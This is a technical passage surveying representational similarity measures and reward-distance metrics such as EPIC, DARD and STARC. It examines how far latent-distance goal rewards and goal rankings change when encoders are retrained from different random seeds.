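Ding and colleagues tested whether the measures give small distances between networks that differ only in their seed. They trained five pairs of BERT models, text-processing networks with 12 layers of 768 units, from different seeds. For each pair, they computed the distance from every layer of one model to every layer of both models. Their canonical-correlation measure was projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the latents.

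According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of a model trained with a different seed than from any layer of its own network. According to CKA, it was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance fell between the two, and distinguished a change of layer from a change of seed only when the layers were four or five apart.

Ding and colleagues count this result against PWCCA because they expect networks that differ only in their seed to be similar. That expectation doesn't help in choosing a measure for distance rewards, because the size of the seed's effect is the unknown there. But the test does show that the apparent size of a seed effect depends heavily on the measure.

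CKA did badly in their second test. They took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components (the directions of variation, ordered by how much variance each accounts for), starting with the smallest. They measured how many they had to delete before the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. With Procrustes distance they had to delete about 85%, and with PWCCA about 55%.

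CKA's insensitivity to small components is partly appropriate for a distance reward, since those components contribute little to most distances. It is a drawback when the states with the highest rewards differ mainly in those components.

### The ReSi benchmark

The largest comparison of these measures is the ReSi benchmark, by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*. It covers 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. There is no general standard for how similar two networks really are, so the benchmark uses six tests, each with its own standard:

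- In two tests, ten networks differ only in their seed, and the measure should give lower similarity to pairs that differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions.
- In three tests, the designers train groups of networks differently, for instance with random labels or with shortcuts in the data. The measure should rate networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups.
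- In the last test, layers of one network should become less similar the farther apart they are.

No measure did best on all three types of data. Averaged over all tests, CKA came first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few people had used for this purpose, did best on images. Orthogonal Procrustes always ranked in the top half, and RSA did not stand out.

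The test of individual predictions is the closest to the subject here, because only the seed varies. Below are the rank correlations between each measure and the difference in predictions, for one network and dataset of each kind:

| Measure | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) | Images (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Procrustes, normalized | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
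| Procrustes, not normalized | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

Most goal-image agents observe images, and on images even the best of these measures only weakly predicts how differently two seeds behave. The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the latents are first divided by their overall size, but on graphs this changes the correlation from 0.63 to −0.18.

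Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, used the benchmark to test new variants of CKA and a related measure that combine several layers of a network. For BERT, one variant's correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.43, against −0.06 for ordinary CKA. For ResNet18, the same variant reached only 0.17, and ordinary CKA 0.36. They conclude that no measure, including their own, performs well across the board. (Combining layers would be of little use for a distance reward anyway, since only the final latent enters the formula.)

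*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found that neighbour overlap was clearly the best measure for a different purpose, predicting how well two separately trained models can be aligned with each other. On identical inputs, its predictive score was 0.82, compared with 0.45 for Procrustes, 0.38 for RSA and 0.34 for CKA.

These rankings are a weak guide for distance rewards because the ReSi tests concern classifiers. A classifier's final layer can amplify some directions of the latent space and suppress others, while a distance reward weights all directions equally. The benchmark's designers also had to construct a standard for comparison, which is unnecessary here because the distances to the goal are the reward and can be compared directly.

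### Scores that chance inflates

Unrelated encoders can also get high scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the CKA of two independent sets of latents grows with the latent dimension relative to the number of observations. If the latents vary equally in all directions, a short calculation (not in the paper) gives a CKA of roughly d/(n + d) for d dimensions and n observations. Two unrelated 192-dimensional encoders would then score about 0.49 on 200 images and 0.09 on 2,000. This could make encoders with more dimensions appear to agree better. The chance level for the overlap of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1), whatever the dimension.

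Their remedy is to shuffle the observations of one encoder, so that each latent gets a wrong partner, and compute the score again. After 200 shuffles, one takes the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and reports

max((score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A calibrated score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 still means perfect agreement. Calibration makes scores easier to compare but does not remove all error. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that in some cases every estimator of CKA or of the squared Procrustes distance is biased.

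Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models. Earlier work had found that more capable models have more similar representations. After calibration, this trend largely disappeared when similarity was measured with CKA, but persisted when it was measured by neighbour overlap. More capable models shared more neighbours, but the distances between neighbours were not more similar. These pairs differed in far more than their seed, but if retrained encoders behave the same way, they could place the same ten states closest to a goal and still rank those ten differently.

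### Comparing distances to the goal

For a distance reward, the most informative comparison uses only the column of each dissimilarity matrix that contains the distances to the goal. In the example, these distances are 1, 1.2, 5 and 6.71 under the first encoder and 1.5, 1.2, 7.5 and 9.49 under the second. Their rank correlation is 0.8, lower than the 0.988 for the whole matrix, and one of the six pairs of states has changed order. Under shuffling, this correlation averages zero for any latent dimension.

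The gap widens as the set grows. A set of 1,000 observations has 499,500 pairs, and only 999 of them include the goal. If a second encoder moved only the goal's latent, and this made the order of the states by distance to the goal random, the correlation between the full distance matrices would still be about 0.998.

Real networks also represent some inputs much less consistently than others. In *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023) gave each input its own score by comparing single rows of the table of inner products. They trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. Overall similarity was high, but on average 710 of the 10,000 test images scored below 0.85, and the two classifiers were more likely to disagree on such images. Images unlike the training data were also more likely to score low. A goal image could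 easily be unlike the training data, for example if it shows an arrangement of objects that the agent has never produced.

Overall similarity scores can even be misleading. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that ImageNet classifiers scored as more similar on global measures for images where their predictions differed than for images where they agreed.

The choice of states can also matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Trained speech models matched this arrangement better than simple sound features did, by 0.0545 on the RSA scale. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average. Changing only the number of vowels had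 no measurable effect.

The states used to compare encoders for a distance reward should be ones that the agent might have to choose between. A random sample of recorded frames contains few states close to the goal, so easy comparisons between near and far states keep the correlation high. Adding frames from the last steps of successful and nearly successful attempts tests the part of the ranking that decides where the agent ends up. It is also better to repeat the comparison for many goals and report the lowest correlations along with the average, since a designer who supplies one goal image depends only on the ranking for that goal.

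## Measuring how far two rewards differ

A policy trained by reinforcement learning depends on both the order of the latent distances and the sizes of the gaps between them. A reward-comparison metric measures how much two reward functions differ, taking these sizes into account but ignoring differences that cannot change the best policy.

### Why raw differences mislead

The simplest measure is the average absolute difference between two rewards over a set of states. The five-state example shows what is wrong with it. These are the states' distances to the goal G, with a third row for a copy of the first encoder whose latents are twice as long:

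| | G | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 5 | 6.71 |
| Second encoder | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 9.49 |
| First encoder, doubled | 0 | 2 | 2.4 | 10 | 13.42 |

The first encoder's rewards differ from the second encoder's by 1.16 on average, and from the doubled copy's by 2.78. But doubling every reward doubles each policy's total, so the best policy stays the same. The second encoder reverses the order of A and B, even though its rewards are closer to the first encoder's on average.

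A second harmless change is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a long run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because every later state's Φ is added once and subtracted once with the same discount. The policy has no influence on Φ(s₀). Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping never changes the best policy, and that any other addition changes it for some reward in some environment.

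### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that neither change affects. Computing it takes three steps.

1. Canonicalize each reward, which removes any shaping. For a move from s to s′ by action a, replace R(s, a, s′) with

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

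   where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping has added γΦ(s′) to the first term, it has also subtracted γΦ(s′) from the second, and the two cancel. Φ(s) cancels in the same way between the first and third terms.
2. Compute the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores positive scaling and constant shifts.
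3. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

D is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. The square root magnifies small disagreements, so a correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07 and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

For a latent-distance reward, the first step is simple. The reward r(s′) = −‖e(s′) − e(g)‖ depends only on the state reached, so the formula reduces to r(s′) minus the average reward. EPIC then depends only on the correlation between two lists of distances to the goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same simplification for a related reward, the similarity between the embeddings of an image and a written task description. With equal weight on the five states, the correlation between the first and second encoders is 0.997, and D is 0.0355. Between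 the first encoder and the doubled copy, D is 0.

EPIC takes little compute. For 25 comparisons in a simple environment, a quick version took Gleave and colleagues 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards took more than four hours. EPIC also predicted the results of training in a maze task, where they trained policies on four learned rewards and scored them with the true one. Two rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward led to average scores of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 from training on the true reward. The other two, at 0.57 and 0.78, led to −27 and −31. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applies EPIC to rewards that language models write and revise, and uses the results to support its claim that later revisions mostly adjust coefficients.

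### What the EPIC guarantee is worth

Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the reward that an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for R₂, and R₁ is the standard. Its regret is at most

16 K ‖R₁‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two best policies. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution.

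The five states show how loose this bound can be. Suppose the agent can reach only A or B, and stays there. The second encoder's reward leads it to B, where it loses 0.2 per step under the first encoder's reward, or 0.2/(1 − γ) in total. In the bound, K is at least 5, because each state makes up a fifth of the distribution, and ‖R₁‖₂ is at least 3.81, the root-mean-square reward. The bound is therefore at least 16 × 5 × 3.81 × 0.0355 ≈ 10.8, divided by 1 − γ. Even an agent that could reach the goal but stayed in state D forever would lose only 6.7/(1 − γ). To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.2 per step, the distance D would have to be below 0.0007.

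So an EPIC distance between the rewards from two seeds is useful mainly for comparison with other EPIC distances on the same states. The bound does show that those states should include the ones the best policy for each encoder would visit.

### How the choice of states hides or exaggerates disagreement

The same two encoders can get almost any score, depending on the states:

| States, equally weighted | Correlation | EPIC distance |
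|---|---|---|
| C, D | 1 | 0 |
| G, A, B, C, D | 0.997 | 0.0355 |
| G, A, B | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| A, B | −1 | 1 |

Including the far states C and D hides the disagreement over A and B, because C and D account for most of the variation in latent distance and both encoders place them far away. Comparing only A and B exaggerates the disagreement, since correlation ignores how small the gap between them is. A distance of 1 between the two rewards is right for an agent that has to choose between A and B, but irrelevant for one that can reach G.

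To test for hidden disagreement, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on states from a random policy and 0.00005 on states from an expert policy. Yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30, about as bad as the worst in the experiment. The distance rose to 0.40 on states from a mixture of the random and expert policies, a mixture that sometimes got around the wall and then strayed.

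An encoder could map some unusual image close to the goal and so give it a falsely high reward. Ma and colleagues saw signs of this when a larger search budget made most pretrained encoders perform worse. Recorded data will rarely contain such images, but one way to find them is to run a planner or a policy on each encoder's reward and add the states it reaches to the set.

The opposite error also appeared in the maze. The distance between one of the good learned rewards and the true reward was 0.036 on states from the random policy, but 0.71 when all the states came from a tiny square away from the goal. The true reward hardly varies inside that square, so small errors in the learned reward dominated the correlation. The rewards from two encoders could likewise appear very different on a set of nearly identical frames, where the differences in latent distance are mostly noise.

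It is therefore best to report EPIC for at least two sets of states: a broad one that mixes random and skilled behaviour, and one restricted to the outcomes the agent might have to choose between. Reporting the spread of distances in each set, in units of that encoder's typical distance, also helps readers tell a large disagreement from a change in the order of states whose distances are nearly equal.

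### DARD: comparing the next step

EPIC's first step averages rewards over all pairs of states, including pairs that no single action could connect, such as a robot being on one side of a room and then on the other. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) found that this can make the comparison unreliable, because a learned reward can take any value on transitions unlike its training data. In a navigation task, policies trained with one learned reward performed as well as those trained with the best rewards in the test, yet that reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69.

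Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state reachable from s by a random action, and S″ is one reachable from s′ in the same way. The correlation and the conversion to a distance are the same as in EPIC. The DARD distance for the same learned reward was 0.03.

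The problem with impossible transitions does not arise for a latent-distance reward, which depends on only one state at a time. DARD still measures something different from EPIC. For such a reward the second and fourth terms cancel, leaving

r(s′) − E[r(S′) | s]

After DARD's canonicalization, the reward measures how much closer to the goal the agent got than it would have on average from state s. EPIC compares which states two encoders place near the goal, while DARD compares which next steps lead toward the goal under each encoder.

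When a camera takes many frames per second, the distance to the goal barely changes in one step, and small irregularities in the latents can outweigh that change. Wulfe and colleagues warn against using DARD in this case and give negative distance to the goal as an example. For a learned reward in a maze, they found a distance of 0.195 with DARD and 0.015 with EPIC. With time steps five times as long, the distances were 0.016 and 0.006. For retrained encoders, it is therefore better to apply DARD to states several frames apart. DARD also has no known regret bound.

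### STARC: comparing the long-run value of actions

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of metrics (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison) with guarantees in both directions. A STARC metric canonicalizes both rewards, divides each by its size, and measures the distance between the results. The canonicalization removes shaping and one more harmless change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. One version, called VAL, fixes a policy π, for example random actions, and computes

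c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)]

where V(s) is the expected discounted reward from s onward under π. This is the advantage of action a, meaning how much better it is in the long run than what π does on average. DARD looks only one step ahead, whereas VAL counts everything that follows.

Two rewards have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Write J₁(π) for the expected discounted total of policy π under R₁, and d for the STARC distance. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under R₂, then

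J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d

for a constant U that does not depend on the two rewards. There are also always two such policies for which the loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d, with another positive constant L. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. EPIC has no such lower bound, and its upper bound depends on the size of the reward instead of the range of totals that the agent can achieve.

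That range makes a large difference in the five-state example. If the agent can move only between A and B, the achievable range is 0.2/(1 − γ) by the first encoder's standard, and choosing B loses all of it. The STARC distance, with Euclidean length in both the second and third steps, is then 2, the maximum. If the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, the distance is only 0.07, and the best policy goes to G under either encoder. The environment's transitions thus partly play the role in STARC that the choice of states plays in EPIC.

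Skalse and colleagues compared 223 metrics on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. They measured how well each metric correlated with the regret of the best policies:

| Metric | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, Euclidean length | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

Eight of the ten best metrics used VAL. These environments have no images or goals, so the results support STARC in general but do not show how large its advantage would be for latent distances.

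Skalse and colleagues had to estimate STARC from samples for a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The distance to the opposite reward was 1.71. They suggest that this error arises because the estimate sums absolute values, so noise always increases it. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly. For retrained encoders, a sensible control would be to estimate the distance between one encoder's reward and a shaped copy of it, and to attribute only the excess over that distance to retraining.

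STARC also costs more. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing V can take about as long as learning a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. With ten encoders and fifty goals, one would need 500 such functions. The cost may be lower here than their objection suggests, because π is the same for every encoder. One set of recorded runs can serve for all of them, with each encoder supplying its own rewards for the same images. (Nyanhongo and colleagues' main complaint about EPIC and DARD, that they go wrong when the data lack most transitions, is less serious for latent distances, since an encoder can compute a reward for any image.)

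### Ranking whole trajectories

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compares rankings instead of sizes. They designed it to check a reward against a person's judgment. The person looks at pairs of trajectories (recorded runs of states and actions) and picks the better one in each pair or declares a tie. The reward ranks the same pairs by discounted total. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b between the two sets of answers:

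σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q is the number in opposite order, X₀ is the number tied only by the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only by the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

To compare two encoders, one replaces the person's answers with the ranking from the second encoder's reward. Muslimani and colleagues note that the formula allows this. One then records a set of trajectories, computes each trajectory's total reward under both encoders for the same goal, and counts the pairs.

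Five trajectories each go straight to a different one of the five states and stay there, and only the rewards after arrival count. Nine of the ten pairs have the same order under both encoders and one is reversed, so σ = 0.8. It is 0.33 for G, A and B alone, and −1 for A and B alone. The term for ties matters when rewards are binary. If a state within 1.3 of the goal counts as success, A succeeds only under the first encoder. Four pairs then agree, none is reversed, and each encoder ties two pairs that the other separates, so σ = 4/√(6 × 6) = 0.67.

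Two encoders can rank states identically by distance to the goal and still give a trajectory different total rewards. Suppose a third encoder's distances are the squares of the first's, which leaves the order of the states unchanged. One trajectory spends a step in C and then four in G, while another spends five steps in B. Without discounting, the first encoder gives them totals of −5 and −6, so the trajectory through C scores higher. The third encoder gives −25 and −7.2, which reverses the order. A rank correlation over single states would not detect this reversal.

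All the trajectories should start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states when comparing averages. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to each trajectory's total reward, which can change how the trajectories rank if their starting states differ. Gleave and colleagues showed this problem with a related measure, the correlation between total rewards over whole episodes. With random starting states, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

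The evidence for the coefficient comes from people who design rewards by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners tuned a reward for a simulated lunar lander. Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when trained on rewards from practitioners who saw the coefficient, and in 20% when trained on rewards from those who did not. This supports using the coefficient as a design aid, but it has no regret bound, and it gives a reversal between nearly equal totals the same weight as one between very different totals. The paper also describes a smooth variant for training reward models, which replaces each agreement or reversal with a value that shrinks toward zero as the totals get closer. This variant would fix the weighting problem for encoders too, if their distances are first put on a common scale.

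### When shaping removes the goal

Many systems reward progress toward the goal instead of closeness to it. Write φ(s) for −‖e(s) − e(g)‖. The reward that Ma and colleagues use is φ(s′) − φ(s), which they split into two parts:

φ(s′) − φ(s) = (1 − γ)φ(s′) + [γφ(s′) − φ(s)]

The bracketed term is pure shaping, and the rest is the ordinary latent-distance reward multiplied by 1 − γ. If γ is below 1, EPIC removes the bracketed term and ignores the multiplier, so two encoders are the same distance apart under the progress reward as under the ordinary one, and differences between seeds remain visible.

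The differences between encoders disappear if the formula is changed slightly to γφ(s′) − φ(s), because removing the shaping then leaves nothing, whatever the encoder. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 starts at distance 5. If it moves to the goal in one step, it receives 5 and then nothing. If it never moves, it receives 0.05 per step forever, and the discounted sum is also 5. Every policy is equally good, so the reward doesn't specify a goal.

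When the canonical reward is zero everywhere, its correlation with any other reward is undefined. A program might stop with an error, or it might correlate rounding errors and print a number that looks like a valid result. STARC handles this case explicitly by setting the distance between two such rewards to 0, which is correct for an agent that acts forever.

Canonicalization is wrong for an agent that stops after a fixed number of steps. Over H steps, γφ(s′) − φ(s) adds up to γ^H φ(s_H) − φ(s₀). A planner that maximizes this total picks the actions whose final state is nearest the goal, as it would with LeWorldModel's terminal cost, and its choice depends entirely on the encoder. The same is true of the progress reward without discounting, because 1 − γ is then zero. For an agent with a short horizon, one should compare the totals over that horizon, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient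 or a simple correlation, without canonicalizing the rewards.

### Several encoders and many goals

Retraining n encoders gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five seeds give ten. For each goal, one computes the distances from the same states to that goal under every encoder, then the EPIC distance between each pair of encoders. Averaging over pairs gives one value per goal, and these values can be averaged over goals. As with the similarity measures, the goals with the worst disagreement are worth reporting separately. The squared EPIC distance is proportional to 1 − ρ, which connects it to the algorithm's share of the reward's variance.

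The correlation should be computed separately for each goal. Suppose that under both encoders the distances to one goal average 5 and those to another average 15, perhaps because the second goal's image is unusual. Within each goal, the distances have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated between the encoders. The correct EPIC distance is then 0.71 for each goal. If the goals are pooled, the gap between their averages raises the correlation to 0.96, and the EPIC distance falls to 0.14.

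EPIC and STARC distances also obey the triangle inequality: the distance between two rewards is at most the sum of their distances to any third reward. That third reward can be the one the designer intended, even though nobody can write it down. If the rewards from two seeds are 0.3 apart, at least one of them must be 0.15 or more from the intended reward on those states, so disagreement between seeds puts a minimum on the error. Agreement between seeds doesn't show that the error is small. Gleave and colleagues suggest that when rewards from different methods or data cluster together, the larger clusters are more likely to be correct. But encoders that differ only in their seed share a method and a dataset, and if all of them ignore whether the cup is upright, their rewards will agree perfectly.

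## How much distances and goal rankings change with the seed alone

To isolate the effect of the seed, researchers train several encoders with the same recipe but different seeds, then compare the distances they produce on the same inputs. They have done this with image classifiers, generative models, and embeddings of words and networks. Retraining usually preserved large differences in distance but reordered items at similar distances, with some exceptions. Studies of the encoders that agents use have mostly compared each encoder with the true state of the environment, which is much weaker evidence of whether two seeds agree.

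### Ten classifiers with different initial weights

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier called All-CNN-C to sort small photographs into ten categories. The copies saw the same images in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All reached similar accuracy, between 84.4 and 85.9%. The researchers then computed each copy's dissimilarity matrix, which contains the 499,500 pairwise distances among 1,000 test images (100 per category). For each of the 45 pairs of copies, they squared the correlation between the two sets of distances to get the shared variance, the fraction of the variation in one copy's distances that can be predicted linearly from the other's.

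Agreement between the networks was almost complete in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44% shared variance in the last layer. In a second architecture, it fell to 71%. Among ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, shared variance was lowest in one late layer, at 62%, and was 84% in the layer before the output. Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on entirely separate photographs of the same categories, and found that new initial weights reduced agreement about as much as new training images did.

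These percentages use correlation distance, which ignores the overall size of the latents. With Euclidean distance, which latent-distance rewards use, the shared variance in All-CNN-C's last layer was 74%, a correlation of 0.86. If the two networks' distances are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the two networks rank a randomly chosen pair of distances in opposite orders with probability arccos(ρ)/π. For ρ = 0.86 that is about 17%, a rough estimate that is not in the paper.

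Part of the Euclidean agreement may have little to do with the goal. Mehrer and colleagues attribute it partly to the fact that Euclidean distance registers how strongly an image activates the network. When they first scaled every latent to the same length, agreement was lower. The squared distance from a state's latent s to a goal's latent g is

‖s − g‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g‖² − 2 s·g

and the term ‖s‖² is the same for every goal. Two encoders that agree mainly about ‖s‖ will both place images with short latents near whatever goal the designer supplies. LeWorldModel's penalty leaves less room for this kind of agreement. If it fully succeeds, the latents follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions, and almost all of them have a length within about 10% of 13.9.

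Agreement between the classifiers' last layers was high after the first pass through the data and fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.91). After about 50 of the 350 passes, each network kept its own arrangement of the images. Klindt and colleagues proved the opposite for LeJEPA in a Gaussian world, where a lower loss forces the representations from different seeds closer together. A classifier's objective rewards separating the categories and leaves much of the rest of the arrangement undetermined.

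Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, increased agreement between seeds. Switching off 60% of the units raised the shared variance (in correlation distance) from 44% to 65%, and averaging the distances over ten runs with dropout still active raised it to 68%. At 80% dropout, agreement fell again. The effect of the seed therefore depends partly on the dropout rate, which people normally choose for accuracy.

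### Distances between categories and within them

To find out where the networks disagreed, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the latents of each category's 100 images and compared the distances between the ten averages. In All-CNN-C's last layer, these distances were much more consistent than those between single images:

| Distance measure | Shared variance, single images | Shared variance, category averages |
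|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 44% | 88% |
| Euclidean distance | 74% | 95% |

By the same rough calculation, 7% of comparisons between category averages would differ between networks, compared with 17% for single images. Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement on pairs of images from the same category fell with depth about as much as agreement on all pairs. Every network therefore placed the categories in roughly the same arrangement, but the order of images within a category depended heavily on the initial weights.

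Averaging 100 latents also removes noise, which could make the averages look stable. To test this, the researchers averaged randomly chosen groups of images instead of categories. The shared variance was mostly between 14% and 81%, below the 88% for real categories, so averaging alone does not explain the result. But random groups all have nearly the same average, so the distances between them are small. The control therefore does not show whether categories are special or whether any large distance would have been equally stable.

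The lower figures are the relevant ones because a latent-distance reward compares single images. Averaging may make GORDON's goal latent less dependent on the seed, but the current state is still a single observation. The analogy with classifiers is also limited, because those networks were trained with labels that marked which distinctions were important, while an encoder trained only on prediction has no labels to separate upright cups from tipped ones.

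### Thirty retrained generative models

Syrota and colleagues tested generative models, the family that includes RIG's encoder. They trained 30 models from different seeds, chose 100 random pairs of test images, and measured the distance between each pair in every model. For each pair, they computed the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the distance across the 30 models divided by its mean. They did this for a small model of three handwritten digits with a two-dimensional latent space, and for a larger variational autoencoder of faces with 64 latent dimensions.

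Geodesic distances were more stable than straight-line distances for both models. Syrota and colleagues show the coefficients as histograms and test the difference between the two kinds of distance, with t-statistics of −8.64 for digits and −22.33 for faces. A t-statistic measures how large the difference between two averages is relative to the noise, so these values are strong evidence that straight-line distances are less stable, but they do not measure how unstable those distances are. The comparison may also favour geodesics, because they were computed with an ensemble of eight decoders, and averaging over decoders removes some of the randomness of training.

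The coefficient of variation is a poor guide to goal rankings because it mixes changes of scale with changes of order. In the running example, states A and B are at distances 1 and 1.2 from the goal:

| Second encoder | Distance of A | Distance of B | Coefficient for A | Coefficient for B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates doubled | 2 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Unchanged |
| First axis stretched by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0 | Reversed |

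With only two encoders, the standard deviation is half the difference between the two distances. The doubled encoder has the higher coefficients, but only the stretched one changes the ranking. Dividing each model's distances by their average before computing the coefficient would remove the effect of scale. The original coefficient is more relevant when the success threshold is fixed.

Syrota and colleagues also compared two models trained from scratch on measurements of gene activity in brain cells. Both models grouped the cells into similar clusters, but the distances between clusters differed considerably between the two models. In Mehrer and colleagues' classifiers, by contrast, the arrangement of the groups was the stable part. However, Syrota and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Moschella and colleagues that Euclidean latent distances are robust enough to be useful in practice.

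### Neighbours in word and node embeddings

A word embedding assigns each word a vector so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained the same algorithms repeatedly with different random initializations and compared each word's ten nearest neighbours. For the word "international", three models trained on arts articles from the *New York Times* shared four of the ten neighbours on average. The nearest word was "metropolitan" in one model, "ballet" in another and "national" in the third. Rare words were generally less stable than common ones, but words of medium frequency ranged from very stable to very unstable.

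Schumacher, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Randomness on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, did the same for the nodes of networks, such as website users linked by friendship. They ran five algorithms 30 times each on the same data. HOPE, which has almost no randomness, gave nearly identical results every time. GraphSAGE gave each node almost entirely different nearest neighbours in each run. With the other three, between 20 and 80% of a node's 20 nearest neighbours were the same in two runs, depending mostly on the data.

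With those three algorithms, the angle between the vectors of two given nodes typically varied by about two degrees or less between runs. The variation was about the same for neighbouring nodes as for distant ones, though with one algorithm it rose slightly with distance. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that many nodes lie so close together that tiny changes in angle can change a node's nearest neighbours.

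Both studies measured closeness by angle, although Wendlandt and colleagues found comparable results with Euclidean distance and two other measures. Most of these embedding algorithms learn a separate vector for each word or node, whereas an image encoder applies one function to every image, which should keep very similar images together under any seed.

### Are coarse rankings stable and fine ones not?

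Schumacher and colleagues' explanation suggests a simple model of when a goal ranking changes. Suppose that a state's distance to the goal under a given seed is a typical value plus a random error with standard deviation σ, independent for each state and seed. Let Δ be the gap between two states' typical distances. With Gaussian errors, a single seed reverses their typical order with probability

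q = Φ(−Δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Two seeds disagree if exactly one of them reverses the order, which has probability 2q(1 − q):

| Gap between the two states | Chance that two seeds disagree about their order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| σ | 36% |
| 2σ | 14% |
| 4σ | 0.5% |

Because the error is the same size everywhere in this model, a comparison between two distances is stable only if they differ by a lot. This fits Schumacher and colleagues' finding that angles stay steady while neighbours change. It also fits Mehrer and colleagues' results for classifiers, since images of the same category lie close together and their distances to any given image differ little.

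Wendlandt and colleagues found that overlap hardly changed between lists of ten neighbours and lists of 100, though the longer lists should overlap more if wider comparisons were always more stable. This is weak evidence against the model, because 100 words are still a small part of a vocabulary of thousands, and words near the cut-off may be as closely spaced at rank 100 as at rank ten.

The brain-cell models are a more serious exception because they violate the assumption of independent errors. When a whole cluster moves, the distances from the goal to all its members change together, so its rank relative to another cluster can change even if the order within it stays the same. A robot's encoder could likewise place all images of a tipped cup nearer to the goal than images of a displaced upright cup under one seed and farther away under another.

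The size of a gap in the latent space also may not match its importance to the designer. A tipped cup may be a complete failure, but if the encoder barely separates tipped cups from upright ones, changing the seed can reverse which ranks closer to the goal. The seed can therefore affect important details of the goal as well as unimportant ones.

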